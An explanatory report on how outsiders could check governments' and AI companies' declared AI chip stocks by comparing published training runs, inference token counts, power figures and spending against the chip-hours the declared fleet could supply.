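# Whole-fleet compute budgets: checking declared AI chips against inference, research and training

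## What is being checked, and why one training run is a weak test

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A developer needs thousands of AI chips to build an advanced model and often many more to run it for customers, and only a handful of firms can make them. This makes chips easier to count than software or ideas, and most detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI start with a count of chips.

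The counting usually starts when a government or company states how many AI chips it has and of what types, which is its declared chip stock. That number may be too low, and the missing chips could do forbidden work unobserved. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training through its hardware, Shavit (2023) proposed that governments track the chip supply chain so that no one could buy chips in secret and then understate the total.

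Inspectors can visit every declared site and still learn little about undeclared ones. Outsiders can also take a model that the party has released, estimate how much computing its training took, and ask whether the declared chips could have done it. The simplest version of this check, which looks at one model at a time, is easy to carry out but weak.

### A declaration that nobody yet has to make

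No international agreement in force requires anyone to declare AI chips. The closest thing is a series of talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though their summit brought no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reported understandings covers chip counts. In June, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms control research centre at Uppsala University, compared existing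 inspection regimes and described a multilateral AI treaty as still to come.

Domestic law comes closer, but it mostly concerns training runs. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if training its general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computing work). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 US executive order that also covered hardware. It told companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

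*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that gives the clearest picture of what a real declaration might look like. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and give each party 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, roughly half a million dollars of hardware at 2025 prices. Each party would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they expect that each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

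Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and expect most existing chips to enter any future regime through declarations. The count they use puts the world total at 20.2 million AI chips, of which its compilers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. The compilers attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. These chips are not necessarily hidden, and many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but the gap is large enough that a false declaration would not look obviously wrong.

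### The units

An H100, for years the standard AI chip, has a peak speed of close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and typically about twice that with coarser 8-bit numbers. Analysts measure a fleet of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e, by dividing its total peak speed by that of one H100. Nvidia's older A100 has a little under a third of the H100's peak speed, so 25,000 A100s make about 8,000 H100e. The largest fleets are now far bigger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the capacity that OpenAI was using in December 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

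No chip sustains its peak speed in practice, because it spends much of the time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish their part. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It typically lies between 20% and 60% during language model training, according to Erben and colleagues. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so a cluster of 2,048 chips provides 49,152 chip-hours a day, regardless of utilisation.

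Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, on tokens in a final training run, the run that produces the model a company releases. That run used 16,384 H100 chips and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Final runs of this kind usually last two to four months.

Developers also use chip-hours for experiments and for running finished models, called inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference, for around a billion users, and research and training. It had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

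### From a released model to a number of chips

A developer who knows its own hardware can work out the size of a training run with a single multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An outsider who wants to test a declaration has to turn this round:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

The party passes if it declared at least as many chips as it needed. If it declared fewer, there is a deficit, and the outsider has grounds to suspect that the party left chips off the list.

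The training FLOP must come from somewhere other than the party's own hardware records, or the test would be circular. The usual shortcut is that training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass needed to learn from it takes about four more. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic, but for Llama 3.1 405B it came within about 6% of a detailed calculation. When an outsider has to guess some of the inputs, the guesses add more error than the rule does. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and from parameters can then differ by up to a factor of two.

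Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the model. For these models, the formula must use only the active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, the example below, using all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would inflate the estimate eighteenfold and could make an honest declaration look fraudulent.

### The test on DeepSeek-V3

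DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, but its developer published nearly every number the test needs. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for the main phase, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final adjustments to its behaviour. Dividing the total by 2,048 gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

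The parameter formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the main phase, that works out at some 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. This is about 34% of the H800's 16-bit peak, comfortably inside the normal range. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and against that higher peak the figure is only 17%. Anyone who mixes the two conventions will be wrong by a factor of two before making any other mistake.)

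Outsiders could have come close to DeepSeek's reported compute without knowing its token count. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) starts from the model's size and a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Its formulas yield 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, some 10% below what DeepSeek reported. The claim that surprised many people, that DeepSeek trained a leading model on a cluster of only 2,048 chips, is therefore consistent with the arithmetic.

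A verifier checking a less forthcoming developer would not know the utilisation or the length of the run. Taking the usual ranges for both, and the 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the formula gives these numbers of chips for a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,170 | 2,110 | 1,580 |
| 40% | 1,580 | 1,060 | 790 |
| 60% | 1,060 | 700 | 530 |

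The true count, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported, falls within the table's range, but the highest estimate is six times the lowest. A verifier who assumed a slow, short run would wrongly accuse DeepSeek of hiding chips. To avoid false accusations, a verifier has to allow for an efficient, long run, and then any declaration above about 530 chips passes.

A deficit can also have an innocent cause, because developers rent chips as well as own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Chinese firms have rented computing power in data centres abroad, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. A country could therefore honestly declare every chip on its soil and still release a model trained partly elsewhere. Before the check begins, the declaration has to specify whether it counts chips owned, chips located in the country,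 or chips used.

### Why the test is easy to pass

Better estimates would narrow the ranges in the table, but they would not fix the main weakness. The test compares one run with the whole declared stock, as if the party had stopped all other work for two months and used every chip to train a single model, which real developers do not do.

Suppose a party has 10,000 chips and uses 2,048 of them for its final training run, while the rest serve customers and run experiments. A verifier with perfect knowledge of the run would calculate that it needed 2,048 chips, so the party could declare only those, conceal the other 7,952, and pass. More generally, if the run uses a fraction *s* of the party's chips, the party can declare as little as that fraction and pass any single-run test, however accurate the estimate.

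DeepSeek said its 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the official training of the model. They exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Those experiments also needed chips, but their chip-hours can't be determined from the published figure.

A second gap is that one training run may take up only a small part of the year. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides 17.9 million chip-hours a year, and training DeepSeek-V3 used 16% of them. The remaining 15 million would cover five more runs of the same size. Checking only that the declared chips could have trained the released model doesn't show what they did for the other ten months, when they could have carried out a forbidden run without any undeclared chips.

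The slack becomes enormous at the scale of today's largest developers. Epoch AI notes that a lab with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. If anything, that estimate is low. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100s, or 8,000 H100e, and 1 million H100e is more than 100 times that.

If a developer with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e declared only a tenth of them, 174,000, it would still have about fourteen times the chips needed for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes about 12,000 at 40% utilisation over 90 days. The false declaration would therefore pass. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, however, and the largest runs have been growing four- to five-fold a year. Two years of that growth would raise the number of chips needed to between 195,000 and 305,000, and the declaration would fail. But at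 60% utilisation over 120 days, the same run would need only half as many chips, and the declaration would pass again. Even a run that keeps up with the trend may therefore not expose a developer that has left 90% of its chips undeclared.

Checking a single training run is still useful. It needs very little information, sometimes only a published model and a rule of thumb, and it would catch a party that declared 100 chips and then released something like DeepSeek-V3. But it shows only that the party had at least a certain number of chips for at least a certain time. Conversely, Erben and colleagues note that a regulator who knows the full computing capacity a customer rents can calculate the largest run the customer could have carried out, but not the size of the run it did carry out.

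Raising the floor means counting the work that the single-run test ignores and comparing the total with the chip-hours available in the same period. Half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. If its 2024 pattern of research spending held, final training runs took less than half of the remainder, or under a quarter of the total. Even a perfect estimate of every final run would therefore account for fewer than 440,000 of its 1.74 million chips. The rest were answering users' requests and running experiments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres keep records of such work for verifiers to check, but an outsider without that access has to estimate it.

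## Setting up the balance: usable chip-hours against the work to be done

A fleet budget adds up all the work that a party's AI chips did over some period, such as a quarter or a year, and compares the total with the chip-hours those chips could have supplied. If the party has declared all its chips and the outsider has counted all their work, the two sides are equal:

usable chip-hours = customer inference + research computing + final training runs + idle time

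Usable chip-hours are the number of installed chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Outsiders estimate customer inference from usage figures or from prices and company accounts. Research computing covers experiments, failed and unreleased training runs, the production of synthetic training data, and staff use of models.

Idle time is the hours in which a chip has no job because it is broken, waiting for the next experiment or held in reserve for busy periods. It does not include low utilisation. A chip that trains a model at 35% of its peak speed is busy for the whole hour, and an outsider who converts FLOP into chip-hours has already allowed for the lost speed, so adding that loss to idle time would count it twice.

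### Deficit and surplus

Suppose a party has 100,000 H100s, which supply 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. It uses 90 million for customer inference, 70 million for research and 30 million for a final training run, and leaves the other 26 million idle.

If the party declares only 60,000 chips, those chips could have supplied about 130 million chip-hours, but the party did 190 million chip-hours of work. The deficit of 60 million chip-hours equals 28,000 chips running without a break all quarter, which suggests that the party has undeclared chips. The party is hiding 40,000, but the outsider's estimate is lower because the calculation assumes no idle time. A single-run test would have missed the hidden chips, because the training run alone needed only about 14,000 chips.

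A surplus of chip-hours supports a different suspicion, that the party is doing undeclared work on declared chips. Suppose the party declares all 100,000 chips, but the outsider can find only 120 million chip-hours of work. Allowing 26 million for idle time leaves 70 million unexplained, enough for 25 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

Both results can have innocent causes. A deficit may come from rented chips or from an overestimate of the party's work. A surplus may mean that the outsider underestimated the research or that many chips stood idle. Idle time is an especially convenient excuse because outsiders have little evidence about it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains the best public estimates of each large developer's computing power, counts the chips available to a developer but does not estimate how many were in use.

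If a party hides chips and uses them only for secret work, the budget still balances because it omits both the chips and the work. A deficit appears only when hidden chips do work that outsiders can see, such as serving customers, or free declared chips to do it.

### Whose chips to count

The supply side is harder to establish than it looks, even though the party has stated a number, because a company can honestly count its chips in several ways. For Google at the end of 2025, the count ranges from about 5 million H100e for all the chips it had bought to about 1.6 million for those running and available to its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Overcounting the supply hides deficits and creates false surpluses, and undercounting does the reverse.

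Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for chips owned and chips used. It counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out in the ownership data, and under the AI developer in the usage data.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows what can go wrong when some companies declare the chips they own and others declare the chips they use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX's own AI lab, xAI, kept running on a second site, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is counted twice if SpaceX declares the chips it owns and Anthropic declares the chips it uses, and is not counted at all if SpaceX declares the chips it uses and Anthropic declares the chips it owns.

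The budget also depends on when a company starts using a site. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100e and assumes that Anthropic began using it at the start of June. On that assumption, a 2026 budget should credit xAI with about 1.0 billion chip-hours at the site for January to May, and Anthropic with about 1.4 billion for the rest of the year.

A national declaration could avoid the problem by counting every chip on the country's territory, whoever owns or rents it. The tally of work would then have to include what foreign customers did there and leave out what domestic companies did abroad.

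### A parent company's other work

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that use AI chips for much else. Google rents chips to outside customers and also runs AI in search, advertising, translation and self-driving cars. Meta uses large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements its users see. These recommender systems have little to do with the chatbots and coding agents that its AI lab develops, but they run on similar chips.

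To estimate DeepMind's share of Google's AI computing, Epoch AI starts from Google's statement that about half of that computing in 2025 went to Google Cloud, which sells computing to others. That half includes some of DeepMind's work, because companies that use DeepMind's Gemini models usually do so through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. Applying that share to the 3.42 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks Google had running gives about 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind.

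Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were probably running. Epoch AI attributes about half of those to Meta's AI lab. Adding a small amount of rented capacity brings the lab's total to just under 1 million H100e.

### Models that run on someone else's chips

Microsoft and other cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and run them in their own data centres. OpenAI's disclosures of its computing capacity probably leave out this computing. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models could equal 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. But Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies serve its models, so its spending probably already covers those chips. Those chips made up roughly a tenth of its total in 2025.

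This can create an apparent deficit even when nothing is hidden. Suppose an outsider counts every token that OpenAI's models produce, including those that Microsoft's customers buy, and compares that work with OpenAI's own 1.74 million H100e. Up to 435,000 H100e of work would then appear to have no chips behind it. To correct this, the outsider must either add Microsoft's chips to the supply or subtract the tokens its customers buy from the work.

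### Chips sold and chips running

A new chip does no work until someone has built it into a server, installed the server in a data centre and switched it on. Nvidia and other makers record the sale much earlier, when they deliver the chip to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers.

The delay between sale and installation greatly reduces the number of chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Only about 16 million of those were running at that point if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two.

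A few months' delay in installing chips matters more because sales have been growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Much of the world's total at any moment is therefore very new, and some of it is not yet installed.

There is little evidence on how long chips take to enter service. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year this had fallen to weeks. Elsewhere, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200, one of its newer chips, for months in early 2025. An average delay can also mislead. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into service at once, so applying a one-year delay to every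 chip would undercount the running fleet.

A verifier who counts every chip sold as supply will see a surplus at any fast-growing company, because some of its chips are not yet installed. Counting only installed chips avoids this, but a party could then claim that chips doing secret work are still waiting for installation. Declarations would therefore need to list both installed and uninstalled chips, so that inspectors could look for the uninstalled ones.

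### From electric power to chips

Where nobody has declared a chip count, outsiders can estimate one from electric power, because companies disclose power more readily than chip numbers and each type of chip draws a fairly predictable amount. OpenAI is the best case. In *a business that scales with the value of intelligence*, it states that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and converts them into chip counts in three steps.

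It first considers whether the power figure covers the computing equipment alone or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only the computing equipment, partly because the whole-site reading would leave OpenAI with a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. After small corrections for rounding and reporting errors, its central estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts (MW).

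An H100 in a typical server accounts for about 1,275 watts, and other equipment raises this by about 14%, to about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s, and the GB200s have the combined peak speed of about 1,210 H100s.

The last step is to estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time, after an installation delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. This gives a mix at the end of 2025 of about 1.5 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip, which works out to about 945 H100e per megawatt.

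Multiplying 1,950 MW by 945 H100e per MW gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes the older and less efficient A100s, gives a central estimate of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The total depends heavily on the chip mix, since the same power would support only 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200.

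| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated fleet | H100e per MW disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,740,000 H100e | 916 |

OpenAI's power grew less than tenfold over these two years while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. An outsider who assumed a fixed number of chips per megawatt would miss almost half of that growth.

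Colossus 1 offers a rough check on the watts per chip, because company statements give its chip count. It has about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that these need about 350 MW, which is close to the 340 MW Epoch records for the site and consistent with Anthropic's "more than 300 megawatts".

OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of its chip count. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing by the rental price of a chip gives about 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, 6% below the power estimate. The two estimates differ more a year earlier, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

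Chip-hours depend on the average size of the fleet over the year, not its size at year-end. If OpenAI had run 1.74 million H100e throughout 2025, it would have had 15.2 billion chip-hours. But it started the year with only 384,000, and if the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was about 900,000 and the total 7.9 billion. OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill supports the lower figure. It works out to about $2.07 an hour over 7.9 billion hours, which is within the range of rental prices in 2024 and 2025, but only $1.07 over 15.2 billion, which is too low. Using the year-end count would have nearly doubled the estimated supply and could have hidden a very large deficit.

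### Why some fleets are harder to estimate

Epoch AI has made estimates for five developers. Their precision depends mostly on what the companies have disclosed.

| Developer | Estimate, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
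| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Company statements and satellite images of two sites |

The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders know much more about what the parent companies bought than about how they divided it. For Google's total purchases, the high end of the interval is only 1.4 times the low end. For DeepMind's share of the running chips, the interval is 32% to 67%, a factor of 2.1, and uncertainty about how many chips were running widens the estimate of DeepMind's total further. For Meta, the interval for the lab's share is 33% to 81%, and Epoch AI calls its own method for this figure "vibe-sy".

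The evidence on the shares also conflicts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's research and training take about 40% of Google's capacity. If Google Cloud takes half, only a tenth is left for advertising, search and consumer use of Gemini, which seems too little.

A verifier could avoid guessing the share by checking Google as a whole. This wider boundary would make the supply of chips easier to estimate, but the work would then include Google's advertising systems and everything its cloud customers do, which is hard to count because outsiders know very little about it.

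Anthropic's interval has a different cause. The main evidence is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip, since much of its fleet is Trainium2, a cheaper chip designed by Amazon. Evidence on where the chips are supports the higher figure. Amazon's two large sites for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e between them, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

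### Why an H100e is not a unit of work

Epoch AI calculates H100e from peak speed with 8-bit numbers. This suits training fairly well, because training is mostly arithmetic. It often suits inference less well, because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to write each token, and this can take longer than the calculation. When it does, the processor is idle much of the time, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would produce hardly any more text.

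Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H200 as exactly one H100e because the two chips have the same peak speed. But according to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory where the H100 has 80, so it can hold larger models or serve more users at once. Trainium2 has only two-thirds of the H100's peak speed but about as much memory. A fleet with many Trainium2 chips, such as Anthropic's, may therefore handle more inference than its H100e total suggests.

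Inference needs also vary by use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can differ substantially in the memory capacity and speed they need per unit of arithmetic. A chatbot and an agent that operates a computer may run best on different chips.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their arithmetic speed, their memory and the links between chips. On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026). The average H100e could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of the work of running agents as a year earlier.

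An outsider who used last year's number of tokens per H100e-hour could thus overestimate the chip-hours needed for agents by nearly 80%. If such work took up half of a fleet, the error alone would add almost 40% to the total and could make an honest company appear to have a deficit. To avoid this, the outsider needs to know how many chips of each type the party has and use each type's inference speed. The register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would supply those counts.

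## Estimating inference from usage

The most direct way to estimate customer inference is to count the text the models process. Companies sometimes publish token counts, and engineers have measured how many tokens per second particular chips can handle, so an outsider can divide the tokens by the speed to get a number of chips. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find how many tokens the party's models processed, and convert the count to tokens per second.
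2. Split the tokens into fresh input, cached input and output. Input is the text a model reads, including any documents and earlier conversation that come with the user's message. Cached input is text the chips have already processed and whose intermediate results the company has kept. Output is the text the model writes.
3. Choose a model of about the right size, because larger models need more work per token.
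4. Find how many tokens per second one chip can process with that model and that mix of tokens.
5. Divide the tokens by that rate to get the average number of busy chips, then add the chips that the party must keep ready for its busiest hours.

Companies that publish any of these figures usually publish only the total in step 1. Outsiders have to estimate the rest, and the speed in step 4 is the hardest.

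### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. For each token, they calculate numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. The chips store these numbers in the "KV cache". During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips run the whole model again and read the entire KV cache.

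Arithmetic speed limits prefill because the chips read the model's parameters from memory once and then use them on thousands of tokens, which keeps the processor busy most of the time. Memory speed limits decode because the chips have to read the parameters and the KV cache again for every token they generate, and they do very little arithmetic per read.

Companies reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, so that a single reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the simplest version of the calculation, for short prompts and a model in which every token uses all the parameters:

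time per token = the longer of
(bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed) and
(2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

The memory time is the same for one user as for a hundred, so adding users doesn't slow generation until the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads. Beyond that point, more users slow everyone down without reducing the chip time per token. The arithmetic and memory times are equal when the number of users is bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory speed). For a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with each parameter stored in half a byte, that is about 310 users.

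Mixture-of-experts models need many more users than this. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why for DeepSeek-V3. Each token uses only a small part of the model, but different requests use different parts, so a large batch may need nearly all of it. The chips then read almost the whole model from memory while doing arithmetic on about a twentieth of it per token. A company with few customers may never fill its batches and will then need more chips per token than a large company running the same model, so its chip use can't be estimated from its token count alone.

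### A rack of GB200s running Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this reasoning to estimate how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. A GB200 rack of 72 chips can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes per second from memory.

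The standard request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. If *B* is the number of users that the rack serves at once, the times in milliseconds for one batch are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Reading and writing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |

Most of these numbers are easy to check. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds. The other 0.3 milliseconds is attention, the arithmetic that relates each token to the earlier ones. One trillion parameters at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack reads in 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill reads them once, while decode reads them a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds. Each decode read also includes about 280 megabytes of KV cache per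 user.

If the rack finished one stage before starting the other, its processors would sit mostly idle during decode. Companies avoid this by using the idle processors for the next users' prefill, a technique called chunked prefill. One cycle then takes as long as the total arithmetic (1.5 × *B* milliseconds) or the total memory time (869 + 0.5 × *B*), whichever is longer. The two are equal at about 870 users, when the rack produces 1,000 tokens for each user every 1.5 × *B* milliseconds, or about 670,000 output tokens per second. With only 100 users it would produce about 109,000, so an outsider who guesses the batch size wrongly can misestimate output by a factor of six.

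Another common technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead and the large model to check them all in one pass. It roughly triples decode speed for a given number of users but does not speed up prefill. With speculative decoding and a more careful treatment of attention, Epoch AI estimates about 610,000 output tokens per second.

Real racks are slower because chips spend time exchanging data and software never uses them perfectly. To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, on Nvidia chips. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowers the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens per second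 per rack, or about 5,600 per chip, while the chips also process eight times as many input tokens.

Without the correction, the formulas overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest runs. The fastest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation from smaller systems.

Software improvements can also change estimates of inference compute within weeks. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, engineers made it run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. It ran very poorly at first, so an outsider's error would not normally be that large. But a benchmark from a model's first weeks may mostly reflect unfinished software.

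### Long prompts and cached prompts

At the end of 2025 the world had about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of its successor, the GB300, with 3.4 million chips in all. Epoch AI estimates that they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The chips, model and answer length are the same in all three cases, so the 40-fold drop in output comes from the longer prompts.

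Attention causes most of the fall. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, and each token attends to up to 16 times as many earlier tokens, so the attention arithmetic in prefill grows 256-fold. The 0.3 milliseconds per user in the table becomes about 75 milliseconds.

Throughput varies much less with prompt length when input tokens are counted along with output. The chips process 180 billion total tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and about 65 billion with 128,000-token prompts, a fall of less than threefold. An outsider who knows a company's total tokens can therefore estimate its inference compute much better than one who knows only its output.

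These figures assume that the chips process every prompt from scratch, which is rarely true for AI agents. An agent takes many steps, and at each one it sends the model the entire conversation so far plus a little new text. If the company has kept the KV cache from the previous step, the chips only need to run prefill on the new text.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) measured this in *AgentX* by replaying recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their DeepSeek V4 tests, the median prompt had 88,000 tokens and the median answer only 413. On two types of Nvidia server, the chips reused over 90% of the prompt tokens. At a reuse rate of 92%, an 88,000-token prompt contains only about 7,000 fresh tokens, slightly less than Epoch AI's standard request. An outsider who treated all 88,000 as fresh would overestimate the tokens that need prefill by a factor of twelve. The sessions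 came from SemiAnalysis staff, whose habits may not be typical, but any agent that resends its history will show this effect to some degree.

Cached tokens still take up memory. The chips must keep the keys and values for the whole conversation in fast memory and reread them for every token of the answer. In the same tests, Nvidia's B300 already had 91% of the prompt tokens cached in its own fast memory. The B200, which has less memory, had only 73% cached there while serving about half as many sessions, and it had to fetch most of the rest from slower memory.

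### Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second

Google publishes the largest token counts of any company. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May 2026, or about 1.2 billion per second. If one token in nine was output, as in the standard request, Google's models were generating about 133 million output tokens per second. At 400,000 output tokens per second per rack, that takes about 330 racks, or 24,000 GB200 chips.

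This is a tiny number for Google. The 24,000 chips equal about 61,000 H100e, less than 2% of the fleet it had running at the end of 2025. (Google mostly uses its own TPUs, so the GB200 is only a stand-in.)

Longer prompts raise the estimate, though not by much as long as the total stays at 1.2 billion. The rates per rack for the longer prompts below assume that a GB200 rack slows down in proportion to the worldwide figures:

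| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Output per rack per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 133 million | 400,000 | 24,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 46 million | 120,000 | 28,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 9.3 million | 10,000 | 67,000 |

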